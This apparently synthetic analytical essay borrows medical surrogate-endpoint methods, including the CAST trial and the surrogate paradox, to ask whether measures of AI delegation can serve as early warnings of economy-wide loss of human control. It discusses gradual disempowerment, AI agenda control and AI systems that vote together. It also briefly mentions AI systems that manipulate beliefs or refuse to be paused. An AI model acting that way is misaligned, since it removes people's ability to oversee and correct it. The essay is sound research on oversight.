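# Surrogate endpoint validation as a model for validating leading indicators of AI delegation

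## What a surrogate endpoint is, and the question it raises about AI delegation

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they ultimately care about, called the target outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives" that is expected to predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. Blood pressure is the usual example. A trial of a hypertension treatment may measure the change in daytime systolic pressure two months after patients enter, although the treatment is meant to prevent strokes, heart failure and death.

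AI policy researchers are now discussing a similar substitution. Some worry that people will hand so much of the economy's work and decision-making to AI systems that they can no longer take it back. It might be too late to respond by the time anyone could observe that outcome directly, so an earlier sign would be valuable, perhaps a figure from software development or another field that automates early. Medicine has decades of experience judging how much evidence such a substitution needs.

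### Surrogates and prognostic markers

A prognostic marker is a measure that predicts the outcome, whether or not changing the measure changes the outcome. Many prognostic markers make poor surrogates. In a surrogate, the International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, looks for a biologically plausible link between the marker and the outcome, epidemiological evidence that the marker predicts the outcome, and trial evidence that effects on the marker correspond to effects on the outcome. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* points out that a simple association therefore does not qualify a marker as a surrogate.

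Two trial protocols show the difference. A kidney disease trial's protocol justified arterial stiffness as a surrogate by citing studies in which stiffness correlated with heart disease and death. The other protocol justified systolic blood pressure by citing an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which the treatments' effects on blood pressure correlated with their effects on cardiovascular events. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline that reproduces both passages, warns that the observational evidence in the kidney protocol is not enough.

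Even blood pressure is a valid surrogate only for particular purposes. Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, analysed 18 trials that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. They estimated that a drug must lower systolic pressure by about 7.1 mmHg more than the control does before one can predict that it will prevent strokes. When they repeated the analysis for deaths from all causes, in largely the same patients, they could not find any such threshold. Because a marker can support predictions about one outcome but not another, *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* says that anyone proposing a surrogate must specify the clinical endpoint, the class of intervention and the population, which together make up the surrogate's context of use.

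Researchers accept these complications mainly because trials that use surrogates are shorter and need fewer patients. The trials that Lassere and colleagues collected followed people for an average of one to eight years, and the largest enrolled 17,354 people, whereas a blood pressure trial can produce results after two months. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* also lists ethical constraints, cost and logistics as reasons, and gives the example of vaccine trials that measure antibodies instead of waiting for people to fall ill. Manyara and colleagues report estimates that 20 to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease area and the definition of a surrogate.

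A short, small trial yields little information about harm. *Does renal denervation require cardiovascular outcome-driven data?* makes this point about a procedure that lowers blood pressure by disabling nerves around the kidneys. Trials that measure its effect on blood pressure need fewer patients, but their short duration limits what they can show about safety. A treatment can also improve the marker and make the outcome worse, as heart-rhythm drugs did in a well-known trial of the late 1980s.

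### Delegation and gradual disempowerment

Delegation means giving AI systems work, review or decisions that people previously handled. A programmer who lets an AI system write a function is delegating, and so is a firm that lets one choose its suppliers. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) uses a narrower term, "AI handoff", for cases where people hand over significant decision-making power.

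*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that ordinary delegation could end in catastrophe, even if no AI system rebels or seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, because firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens, and people lose much of their deliberate influence too, since a strike has little force when the employer does not need the strikers.

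Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A firm that lets an AI system manage its purchasing may get better prices, and a competitor that keeps a person in charge of every order may lose business until it does the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to put similar pressure on governments. They also doubt that one institution could reliably make up for the failure of another. For instance, a state could tax AI companies and distribute the money, but its citizens would then depend on it for their income while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Growth might remain high throughout, in which case the usual economic statistics would not reveal the problem. The end point is loss of human control, meaning that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or reverse what the economy's AI systems do.

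This argument rests on incentives and historical analogies, such as oil-rich states that can do without taxpayers, and it has critics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms in such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts accumulated delegation as one possible route to permanent disempowerment but denies that dependence necessarily leads there. It defines such disempowerment as people losing both their influence and, permanently, any realistic means of restoring it. An economy could therefore delegate nearly everything to AI and remain under human control, provided that people could still revise the arrangement. Measuring the amount of delegation thus gives at most a marker, and its relation to disempowerment is an open question.

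### Why watch one sector

A sector signal is a repeated measurement of delegation in one sector, proposed as an early sign for the whole economy. Software development, and AI research in particular, is the obvious candidate because it automated early and keeps detailed electronic records of who did what. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The company suggested that its experience might be an "instructive harbinger of broader societal transformation", but acknowledged that its staff had early access to the best tools and worked in a relatively stable field. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) later reported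 that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

It is less clear what such numbers imply about control, even within the sector. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets, and gives reasons why automation could widen or narrow the gap. AI systems leave logs that people can audit, and they may free researchers to spend more time on checking. But companies may also employ fewer people who are able to check the work, and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives some support to the pessimistic side, arguing from research on automation that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills an overseer needs.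 Large cohort studies and randomised trials established that high blood pressure is dangerous and that lowering it prevents strokes, but, as Chan and colleagues note, there is still little data on the consequences of automating AI research.

*The Agentic Economy* (2026) offers a reason not to rely on any single sector. It finds signs of the transition in investment, business adoption, industrial robots, electricity demand and labour-market projections, and concludes that no one indicator can capture it.

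### Forecasting and judging a policy

People could use a sector signal for two different purposes, the first of which is forecasting. A forecaster needs the probability of the outcome *Y* to differ appreciably between high and low values of the signal *S*, and needs that pattern to persist, but does not need to know why it holds. For example, economists watch building permits for signs of a recession without assuming that a government could prevent one by issuing more permits.

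The other purpose is to judge a policy, which depends on effects. Suppose an intervention changes the signal by τ<sub>S</sub> and the outcome by τ<sub>Y</sub>. Approving the intervention based on the signal requires τ<sub>S</sub> to predict τ<sub>Y</sub>, and a strong correlation between *S* and *Y* does not guarantee this. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) describes a medical case. An AI model may accurately predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Running the model before and after treatment shows whether the predicted risk falls, but this result is informative only if the drug changes the risk of heart failure through a mechanism that the model detects. For many models, nobody knows which mechanisms those are.

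Medicine's strict criteria for surrogates address the policy question. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives the strongest form of the requirement, which is that the marker must correlate with the outcome and the treatment's effect on the marker must fully capture its effect on the outcome. A leading indicator of delegation may not have to meet that standard. If software teams stop reading AI-written code two years before accountants stop checking AI-prepared accounts, the software figure is a useful warning regardless of what connects the two. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of early warning when it suggests that methods like time-series forecasting might reveal disempowerment before its worst effects.

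The weaker standard is enough only until someone acts on the figure. In an invented case, the share of code changes that go live without a human reading them rises from 20 to 60%, and other sectors follow. A regulator responds by requiring a named person to approve every change, and the share drops to 5%. But each reviewer now faces 200 changes a day and approves most of them within seconds, so people are no better able to catch or reverse a mistake than before. The share was a good forecast of what other sectors would do, but a bad guide to the policy's effect. It is probably no longer a good forecast either, because a low share doesn't indicate what it did before the rule.

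Acting on a signal can also remove the evidence needed to check it. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, analyses this problem for companies that score changes to their AI products with automated tests, known as evals, and release some changes on the score alone. The company no longer runs experiments on real users for those changes. If good scores stop leading to good results for users, the remaining experiments may not show it. Schultzberg proposes that the company keep running experiments on a random sample of the changes it would otherwise release without one.

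Forecasting also requires evidence. A cardiologist can check a prediction of stroke against the many patients who went on to have one, but no economy has yet lost control to AI systems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the same gap across the field, which lacks the record of historical incidents that mature risk disciplines use to test their models. The forecast has two links. The first is that delegation in software precedes delegation elsewhere, which researchers can check with data they will have within a few years. The second is that widespread delegation precedes loss of control, which they can only argue about for now.

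### Matching the terms

Applying the medical tests to delegation requires a counterpart for each element of a clinical trial. The pairings below are a proposal, since the medical literature does not cover delegation and the AI literature has no equivalent list.

| Clinical trial | Blood pressure example | Counterpart in delegation | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with high blood pressure | A firm or team that uses AI systems | Fair. Firms are numerous, but they copy and compete with one another |
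| Treatment | A drug that lowers blood pressure | A rule, tool or practice that changes how much people delegate | Fair. Companies can vary it on purpose, but the tools change every few months |
| Trial | A comparison of patients assigned at random to the drug or to placebo | A comparison of firms, teams or regions with and without the rule or tool | **Weak.** Firms usually choose for themselves, and a study inside one sector cannot measure control of the economy |
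| Marker | Systolic pressure | The sector signal, such as the share of code changes that nobody reads | Fair. It is measurable, but its meaning may drift |
| Target outcome | Stroke | Loss of human control of the economy | **Weak.** It has no agreed definition and no past cases |

The outcome row is weak for reasons besides the lack of data. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the current discourse on the subject "both diverse and divided", so two researchers could look at the same economy and disagree about whether the outcome had occurred. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures of human influence, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but admit that few external reference points exist for checking them.

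Another difficulty is that blood pressure and stroke can both be recorded for the same patient, but loss of control in the relevant sense happens to the economy as a whole, not to individual firms. Researchers therefore cannot compare firms to see whether those with a high signal lost control of the economy more often. Schultzberg faces a milder version of this problem, because evals score a model's outputs while the outcome concerns what users do. He solves it by comparing effects across many product changes instead of individual records. The same approach could work for delegation in principle, but every intervention in the comparison would need a measured effect on control of the economy. It would be practical to measure control inside each firm instead, for example by testing whether staff can still catch errors or do the work by hand, but that measure would be a second surrogate and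 would need its own validation against the economy-wide outcome.

A limited search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no study that tried to validate a sector signal against economy-wide loss of control. Chan and colleagues propose measures of automation and oversight for companies to collect, but do not test whether these predict anything beyond AI research. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with AI systems, but connects them to economy-wide loss of control only by argument.

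Schultzberg's paper is the closest precedent because it applies the medical method to decisions about AI systems, treating each product change as a trial. He tested the method on 183 interventions from a public archive of experiments by the media site Upworthy. The effects on the evals and on users were both measured precisely, but they were only weakly related. His decision rule would have required an experiment on real users before releasing or rejecting any of the changes.

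## How a marker can improve while the outcome gets worse

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, often without noticing them. Patients who have these extra beats frequently are more likely to die suddenly because their heart's rhythm fails. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to prevent some of these deaths too. According to Maloney's (1989) editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, drug manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, in early 1989.

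Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. Beta blockers, an older group of heart drugs, did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they might have worked in some other way. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US government institute that sponsored the research, describes the institute's first step, a 1982 pilot study that compared four drugs with placebo in 500 patients to find out whether any could suppress extra beats effectively and safely. The results were good enough to justify a full trial, but as Maloney points out, the pilot was not designed to test whether suppression reduced deaths.

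The full trial began enrolling patients in 1987 and used encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. Eligible patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Before randomisation, doctors openly tried the drugs on each patient. Patients continued only if a drug cut their extra beats by at least 80% and their runs of consecutive extra beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients and randomly assigned the 1,727 (75%) who passed this test to an active drug or a placebo.

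The run-in made the trial an unusually favourable test of the marker, because it limited the comparison to patients whose extra beats the treatment had suppressed. If suppression saved lives, it should have done so in this group.

An independent board monitored deaths during the trial. Slides by DeMets, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, show that the monitoring plan included a statistical boundary for benefit and an advisory boundary for harm. In April 1989 the board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that much of the excess came from the events the drugs were meant to prevent. Thirty-three patients on the drugs had died of a rhythm failure or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with nine on placebo.

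Journal Watch, a newsletter that summarises medical research, gives the final counts after an average of 10 months: 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The risk ratio is

(63 / 755) ÷ (26 / 743) = 8.3% ÷ 3.5% ≈ 2.4

The drugs therefore caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. Fleming and Powers (2012), in *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, write that the drugs tripled the death rate, but the final figures support a somewhat smaller increase.

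Moricizine remained in the trial because the early data did not show significant harm. The investigators changed the protocol to enrol patients at greater risk, who had more to gain from a drug that worked. They stopped this second phase early as well, because too many patients died of heart problems during their first two weeks on moricizine and the drug had little chance of showing a long-term benefit (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

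Pratt and Moye (1990) note in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the manufacturers' earlier data on encainide and flecainide covered more than 3,000 patients without revealing a danger of this size. Sudden death is common enough after a heart attack that a doctor who lost a patient would probably have blamed the disease, so a placebo group was needed to show how many of the patients would have lived without the drugs.

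The number of deaths outside the trial is uncertain. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) repeats an estimate that flecainide alone killed more than 50,000 people. Applying the trial's excess death rate to 200,000 users gives nearly 10,000 deaths over ten months, but many of those users had different conditions from the trial's patients, so the rate may not have applied to them.

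Bone density has misled researchers in the same way. DeMets describes a trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, against 24 in the comparison group.

### Four causal patterns of failure

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into four causal patterns in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996). Their patterns concern diseases and drugs, and the delegation counterparts below are hypothetical.

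**The marker is not on the causal pathway.** A marker and an outcome may be correlated only because both depend on something else. Pregnant women with HIV who have low counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to pass the virus to their babies. Fleming and Powers argue that raising the count late in pregnancy with the drug interleukin-2 would not protect the baby, because the amount of virus in the mother's blood drives both the cell count and the risk of transmission. In AI delegation, a similar marker might be the length of engineers' review comments on AI-generated code. Experienced reviewers with enough time may write longer comments and also catch more errors. Requiring a minimum length would produce longer comments, possibly written by AI, but would not give reviewers more experience or time.

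**The treatment affects only one of several pathways.** A Swedish trial compared two whooping cough vaccines with a control. One vaccine produced the stronger response on two leading antibody measures but reduced cases by only 58%, while the other reduced them by 85%. Fleming and Powers think the second vaccine probably worked better because of immune responses that the two measures did not cover. Similarly, a bank might require a person to approve every loan that its AI system recommends. The share of loans granted without human approval would fall to zero, but the system might still affect customers by other routes, such as deciding which of them receive offers and which complaints reach the staff.

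**The treatment works by a route that the marker does not measure.** This pattern leads people to reject something useful. Children with chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder, get repeated serious infections. Researchers planning a trial of interferon-gamma considered measuring how well the children's cells killed bacteria, which would have made the trial smaller and shorter. They counted infections instead, and found that the drug reduced them by 70% with no detectable effect on bacterial killing. Similarly, a company might build a tool that lets staff undo any AI decision within an hour, and train them to use it. Staff could then reverse mistakes that used to be permanent, but the share of decisions made by AI would stay the same, or rise as managers became more comfortable delegating, so a regulator who watched only that share would see no benefit.

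**The treatment has effects that bypass the marker.** Fleming puts the heart-rhythm drugs in this category. He gives another example in a talk published in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011). Patients with kidney failure often have a low hematocrit, the proportion of red cells in the blood. In a trial of two doses of a drug that stimulates red cell production, each 10-point increase in hematocrit was associated with a 30% lower risk of death. The high dose raised hematocrit by nearly 10 points more than the standard dose, so it should have reduced deaths by at least 25%. Instead the death rate was 30% higher, probably in part because the drug promoted blood clots. The same could happen in delegation if a sign-off rule took up the time of the experts who used to audit the AI system and practise running the business without it. Sign-offs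 would increase, but the firm would become less able to manage if the system failed.

When a marker is off the causal pathway, or on only one of several, people who rely on it usually adopt a treatment that does less good than they hoped. For the outcome to get worse, the treatment generally has to do some harm. Rules about human oversight seem especially likely to do harm, because most of them use up the scarce attention of skilled people.

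### Why blood pressure has held up

Fleming and Powers rank outcome measures by the evidence behind them. They put blood pressure among the validated surrogates, directly below outcomes such as death and stroke, and CD4 counts in the lowest group. Blood pressure ranks high partly because several classes of drug lower it by different means, such as removing salt and water or relaxing the arteries, and their effects on pressure correspond to their effects on cardiovascular events. If one class had prevented strokes through an unrelated action, the others would probably not have shown the same pattern. High pressure itself also plausibly damages arteries, and large trials have shown that the harms of the established drugs are small compared with their benefits.

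Evidence from a variety of treatments is good but has limits, as Fleming warns in his Institute of Medicine talk. Blood fats once appeared to meet a similar standard, since statins lowered LDL cholesterol and prevented deaths. Torcetrapib, taken with a statin, then improved both LDL and HDL cholesterol, but researchers stopped the trial early because more patients on torcetrapib were dying or having heart attacks and strokes. The drug probably had harmful effects that statins do not, so the earlier statin trials could not have revealed them.

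The same caution would apply to a sector signal. Suppose several kinds of staffing rule reduced unreviewed AI decisions and also left people better able to correct mistakes. That would be a reason to trust the signal when judging another staffing rule, but a much weaker reason to trust it when judging a liability law, which changes firms' behaviour by other means.

Fleming also says that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least". In his example, an analysis of 18 colon cancer trials found that treatments which delayed or prevented the cancer's return improved survival in proportion. But the cancer's return is already a large step towards death, so using it as the endpoint saves relatively little time. A delegation signal may face the same trade-off. Evidence that staff can no longer run a power grid without AI would be a strong sign of lost control, but it would arrive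 late.

### The surrogate paradox

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the marker, the marker goes with better outcomes, and yet the treatment worsens the outcome. To state it formally, let *S*(1) and *Y*(1) be the marker and the outcome that a patient would have with the treatment, and *S*(0) and *Y*(0) those the same patient would have without it. Higher values are better for both, and *E* stands for the average over all patients. The paradox is present when all of these hold:

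- τ<sub>S</sub> = *E*[*S*(1) − *S*(0)] > 0
- *S* and *Y* are positively associated
- τ<sub>Y</sub> = *E*[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] < 0

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses a more demanding definition that replaces the association between marker and outcome with a causal effect, so improving the marker would itself improve the outcome on average. Even then, the treatment can do harm overall.

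The statistician Tyler VanderWeele identified three sources of the paradox and proposed a question about each to ask of any prospective surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists these questions. The first is whether the treatment might harm the outcome directly, without going through the marker, as the heart-rhythm drugs probably did. The second is whether the marker and the outcome might be associated because some other factor influences both, which is called confounding. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer, but Fleming and Powers point out that this may be because stronger patients are more likely both to respond and to survive. If so, a drug that shrinks more tumours might not extend anyone's life, and if it doesn't, even a small toxic effect would be enough to shorten lives.

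The paradox can also occur without any direct effect, if the treatment changes the marker in different people from those who would benefit from the change. In an invented example, a drug corrects the marker in 60 of 100 patients. Of these, 40 would do well with or without the correction, and 20 would do well only without it. The drug has no effect on the marker in the other 40, who all do badly but would recover if something corrected it.

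Correcting the marker in everyone would help 40 people and harm 20, so correcting it is beneficial on average. The drug also improves the marker on average, but it harms 20 people and helps nobody, so the number who do well falls from 60 to 40. The marker would still look excellent to a doctor who looked only at the treated patients, because 40 of the 60 with a corrected marker did well and none of the others did.

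A good average effect can also hide harm to some individuals. Ma and colleagues call this the individual surrogate paradox and give the example of warfarin, which prevents strokes but causes fatal bleeding in some patients. For delegation, a rule might improve human control in most firms but weaken it in a few that run payment systems or electricity grids. Whether the average mattered would depend on how much the rest of the economy relied on those few firms.

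### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Statisticians have looked for conditions under which a better marker guarantees that the treatment does not make the outcome worse on average. Meeting the Prentice criteria, the classic test of a surrogate within a single trial, is not enough. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together are sufficient:

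1. Within both the treated and the untreated group, patients with higher marker values tend to have better outcomes.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the marker upwards. For any value *s*, at least as many treated as untreated patients have a marker above *s*.
3. Among patients with the same marker value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not.

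A short derivation shows why these are enough. Write μ<sub>1</sub>(*s*) for the average outcome of treated patients whose marker equals *s*, and μ<sub>0</sub>(*s*) for the same average among untreated patients. The treatment's effect on the outcome is then the sum of two parts:

τ<sub>Y</sub> = *E*[μ<sub>1</sub>(*S*(1)) − μ<sub>0</sub>(*S*(1))] + *E*[μ<sub>0</sub>(*S*(1)) − μ<sub>0</sub>(*S*(0))]

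The first part compares treated with untreated patients at equal marker values, and the third condition prevents it from being negative. The second part is the gain expected from the better marker if the old relation between marker and outcome still held. It cannot be negative if higher marker values go with better outcomes and the treatment shifts marker values upwards. If neither part is negative, the total cannot be negative.

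The derivation also helps identify which condition failed in the heart-rhythm trial. The drugs suppressed extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats generally lived longer. If that relation also held within the trial, patients on the drugs must have fared worse than patients on placebo who had the same number of extra beats. Researchers could not have learned this from the marker alone, because checking the third condition requires outcomes from both groups.

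*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) identifies two practical problems with such conditions. First, they are sufficient but not necessary, so a treatment can violate one and still be beneficial. Second, researchers can check them only in an earlier study that measured the outcome, and the relation between marker and outcome may have changed by the next study, which measures only the marker.

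They ask how much the relationship between marker and outcome would have to change before the treatment became harmful. They estimate μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub> from the old study and generate many pairs of curves that differ from these by a limited amount. They then combine each pair with the marker values from the new study to calculate the effect on the outcome. The "resilience probability" is the proportion of these effects that are negative, so a high value is a bad sign despite the name. If small changes to the old curves are enough to make the estimated effect harmful, the surrogate is a poor basis for a decision.

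The answer depends on which curves the analyst considers plausible, and a single earlier study gives little guidance on that. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends the approach to cases with several earlier trials. In studies of delegation, either method would have to allow for large departures, because the AI tools and the work that people check can change considerably between studies.

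### A worked example: human sign-off

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 1,000 of them contain an error. Human reviewers sign off on 20% of the decisions and catch 60% of the errors in them. A regulator wants more human control and requires sign-off on 90% of decisions. The company complies without hiring anyone, so each reviewer handles four and a half times as many decisions. The time spent on each decision falls from nine minutes to two, and reviewers now catch only 10% of the errors in the decisions they review.

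| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with human sign-off | 20% | 90% |
| Errors caught within signed-off decisions | 60% | 10% |
| Errors caught across all decisions | 12% | 9% |

The last row assumes that errors are spread evenly over the decisions and that errors in decisions without sign-off are never caught. Before the rule, reviewers checked decisions containing 200 of the 1,000 errors and caught 120 of them; afterwards, they checked decisions containing 900 and caught 90.

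The derivation above applies here with each faulty decision as a patient, sign-off as the marker and catching the error as the outcome. The regulator expected reviewers to remain as careful as before, in which case raising sign-off from 20% to 90% would have increased the share of errors caught by 70% × 60% = 42 percentage points. But their catch rate fell by 50 points on 90% of the errors, which reduced the share caught by 45 points. The net effect was a loss of 3 points.

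The marker would still look sound to someone who checked it after the rule came in. Reviewers catch 10% of the errors in signed-off decisions and none in the rest, so sign-off still goes with better outcomes, and the rule has increased sign-off. Only the condition about equal marker values fails, because signed-off decisions are much less safe under the rule than they were before. This happens even if everyone complies in good faith and nobody tries to manipulate the figure.

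A modest increase in staff might have been enough to make the rule work, since with sign-off at 90%, reviewers need to catch more than 13.3% of the errors they see to beat the original 12% overall. Alternatively, the company could have kept sign-off at 20% and sent reviewers the riskiest decisions. If those contained half of all errors and reviewers still caught 60% of the errors they saw, the company would catch 30% of all errors, two and a half times as many as before, with no change in the marker.

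A real company would not know how many errors its AI system made, though it could estimate the catch rate by planting known errors among the decisions. Even an accurate catch rate would measure only part of control, because reviewers might spot most of the system's mistakes and still be unable to reverse them, or to run the business while someone repaired the system.

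## Defining loss of human control as a measurable outcome

Researchers must define the target outcome before they collect data to validate a surrogate. In a stroke prevention trial, doctors agree in advance which symptoms and scan results make an event a stroke. There is no agreed rule like this for loss of human control, so one researcher might count a sector signal as a correct warning and another might count the same signal as a false alarm.

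The lack of past cases makes such a rule hard to write, but waiting for a case is a poor option. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, gives three reasons why people might never regain control: the AI systems in charge would have to decide to hand it back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and AI systems would be part of so many institutions that removing them would be very costly. Death is irreversible too, but doctors can use what they learn from some patients' deaths to treat others. Because there is only one world economy, there would be no other case to which people could apply what they learned from losing control.

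### Competing definitions

Most writers on loss of control mean losing control of AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people should care more about losing control of other things, such as the food supply. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: the ability to set and change goals; a working cycle of observing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with disruptions; and subsystems whose own goals do not conflict with the main goals. By this definition, people could control their food supply without controlling every AI system involved in it, and they could lose control of it through a disruption that left no AI system in charge.

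*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) similarly defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and derives metrics that an AI system could try to increase. It lists possible side effects, including AI systems that manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause them. People could therefore score highly on this measure and still be unable to pause the system.

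A narrower definition of loss of control is that people cannot direct, correct or reverse what the economy's AI systems do. This is easier to test. Researchers can ask whose agreement a decision requires, whether people catch and fix errors, and whether they could take the work back.

### Metrics for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and, separately, AI's share. They would also measure how much AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by AI systems, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. In politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough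 guide to whether people can understand it, and whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point, such as the sensor inside an artery that a doctor can use to check a blood pressure cuff. If AI's share of GDP rose from 10% to 20%, researchers could not tell whether human influence had halved or stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues also leave open where the tipping points are. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that the concept of human control still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military AI alone.

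Most of these metrics count what AI systems do, so they are candidates for leading indicators, not for the outcome. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms is an exception because it concerns whether people's actions still change anything.

### Who can settle a decision

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. A coalition is decisive for a choice if its members can settle it by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. The model has three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

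Human influence can erode in three ways. An organisation can remove people from a decision (disenfranchisement) or give AI systems a say in it (AI enfranchisement). AI systems can also shape which alternatives reach the people who decide, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. The end state of the model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A company whose human founder decides everything would also fit this description, so it matters who is in the coalitions as well as how many there are.

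A hypothetical example shows how these metrics differ from a count of AI systems. A five-member investment committee decides by majority vote. The firm replaces the human members one at a time with AI systems that always vote together, as copies of the same model might.

| AI seats | AI share of seats | Human votes the AI systems need to win | Can the humans outvote the AI systems? | Minimal decisive coalitions |
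|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No AI systems | No AI systems | 10 |
| 1 | 20% | 2 | Yes, if 3 of the 4 agree | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 1 | Yes, if all 3 agree | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | No | 1 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | No humans left | 1 |

The last column counts the AI systems as one member, since they never disagree. With two AI seats, the four minimal coalitions are the AI pair with each of the three humans, and the three humans together.

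Each replacement raises the AI share by 20 points, but only the third gives the AI systems control. With two AI seats, every winning side still includes a human, whereas three AI systems can win without any, which is the model's end state. The fourth and fifth replacements don't change who decides. The number of minimal coalitions gives some warning, because it falls from ten to four one step before the humans lose control.

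The result depends on the AI systems voting together. If three AI systems judged proposals independently and often disagreed, the two remaining humans would still decide many votes. Anyone using this metric would therefore need to measure how often the AI systems agree, for instance by having them all vote on the same past proposals.

Agenda control is harder to detect. Suppose people hold all five committee seats, but an AI system chooses the three proposals they see from 200 submissions. An analysis of the final vote would show only human voters. Boudreaux calls this route "practically invisible" because people would not know what the AI system had left out. The firm could check by having staff draw up their own shortlists for a random sample of meetings and recording how often the committee prefers a proposal that the AI system rejected.

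Extending the model to a whole economy would be difficult because markets settle many questions without a vote, and researchers would have to choose which decisions matter most. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. These areas would be a sensible place to start measuring. But a person who holds a seat may approve whatever the AI system recommends, and counting coalitions would not reveal this.

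### What adoption figures leave out

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects more broadly in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose any power that mattered, and many would welcome the help. He also contrasts artists who can realise a particular vision with people who prompt an image generator and choose among the results, which he compares to curation. An adoption figure could count both groups as AI users.

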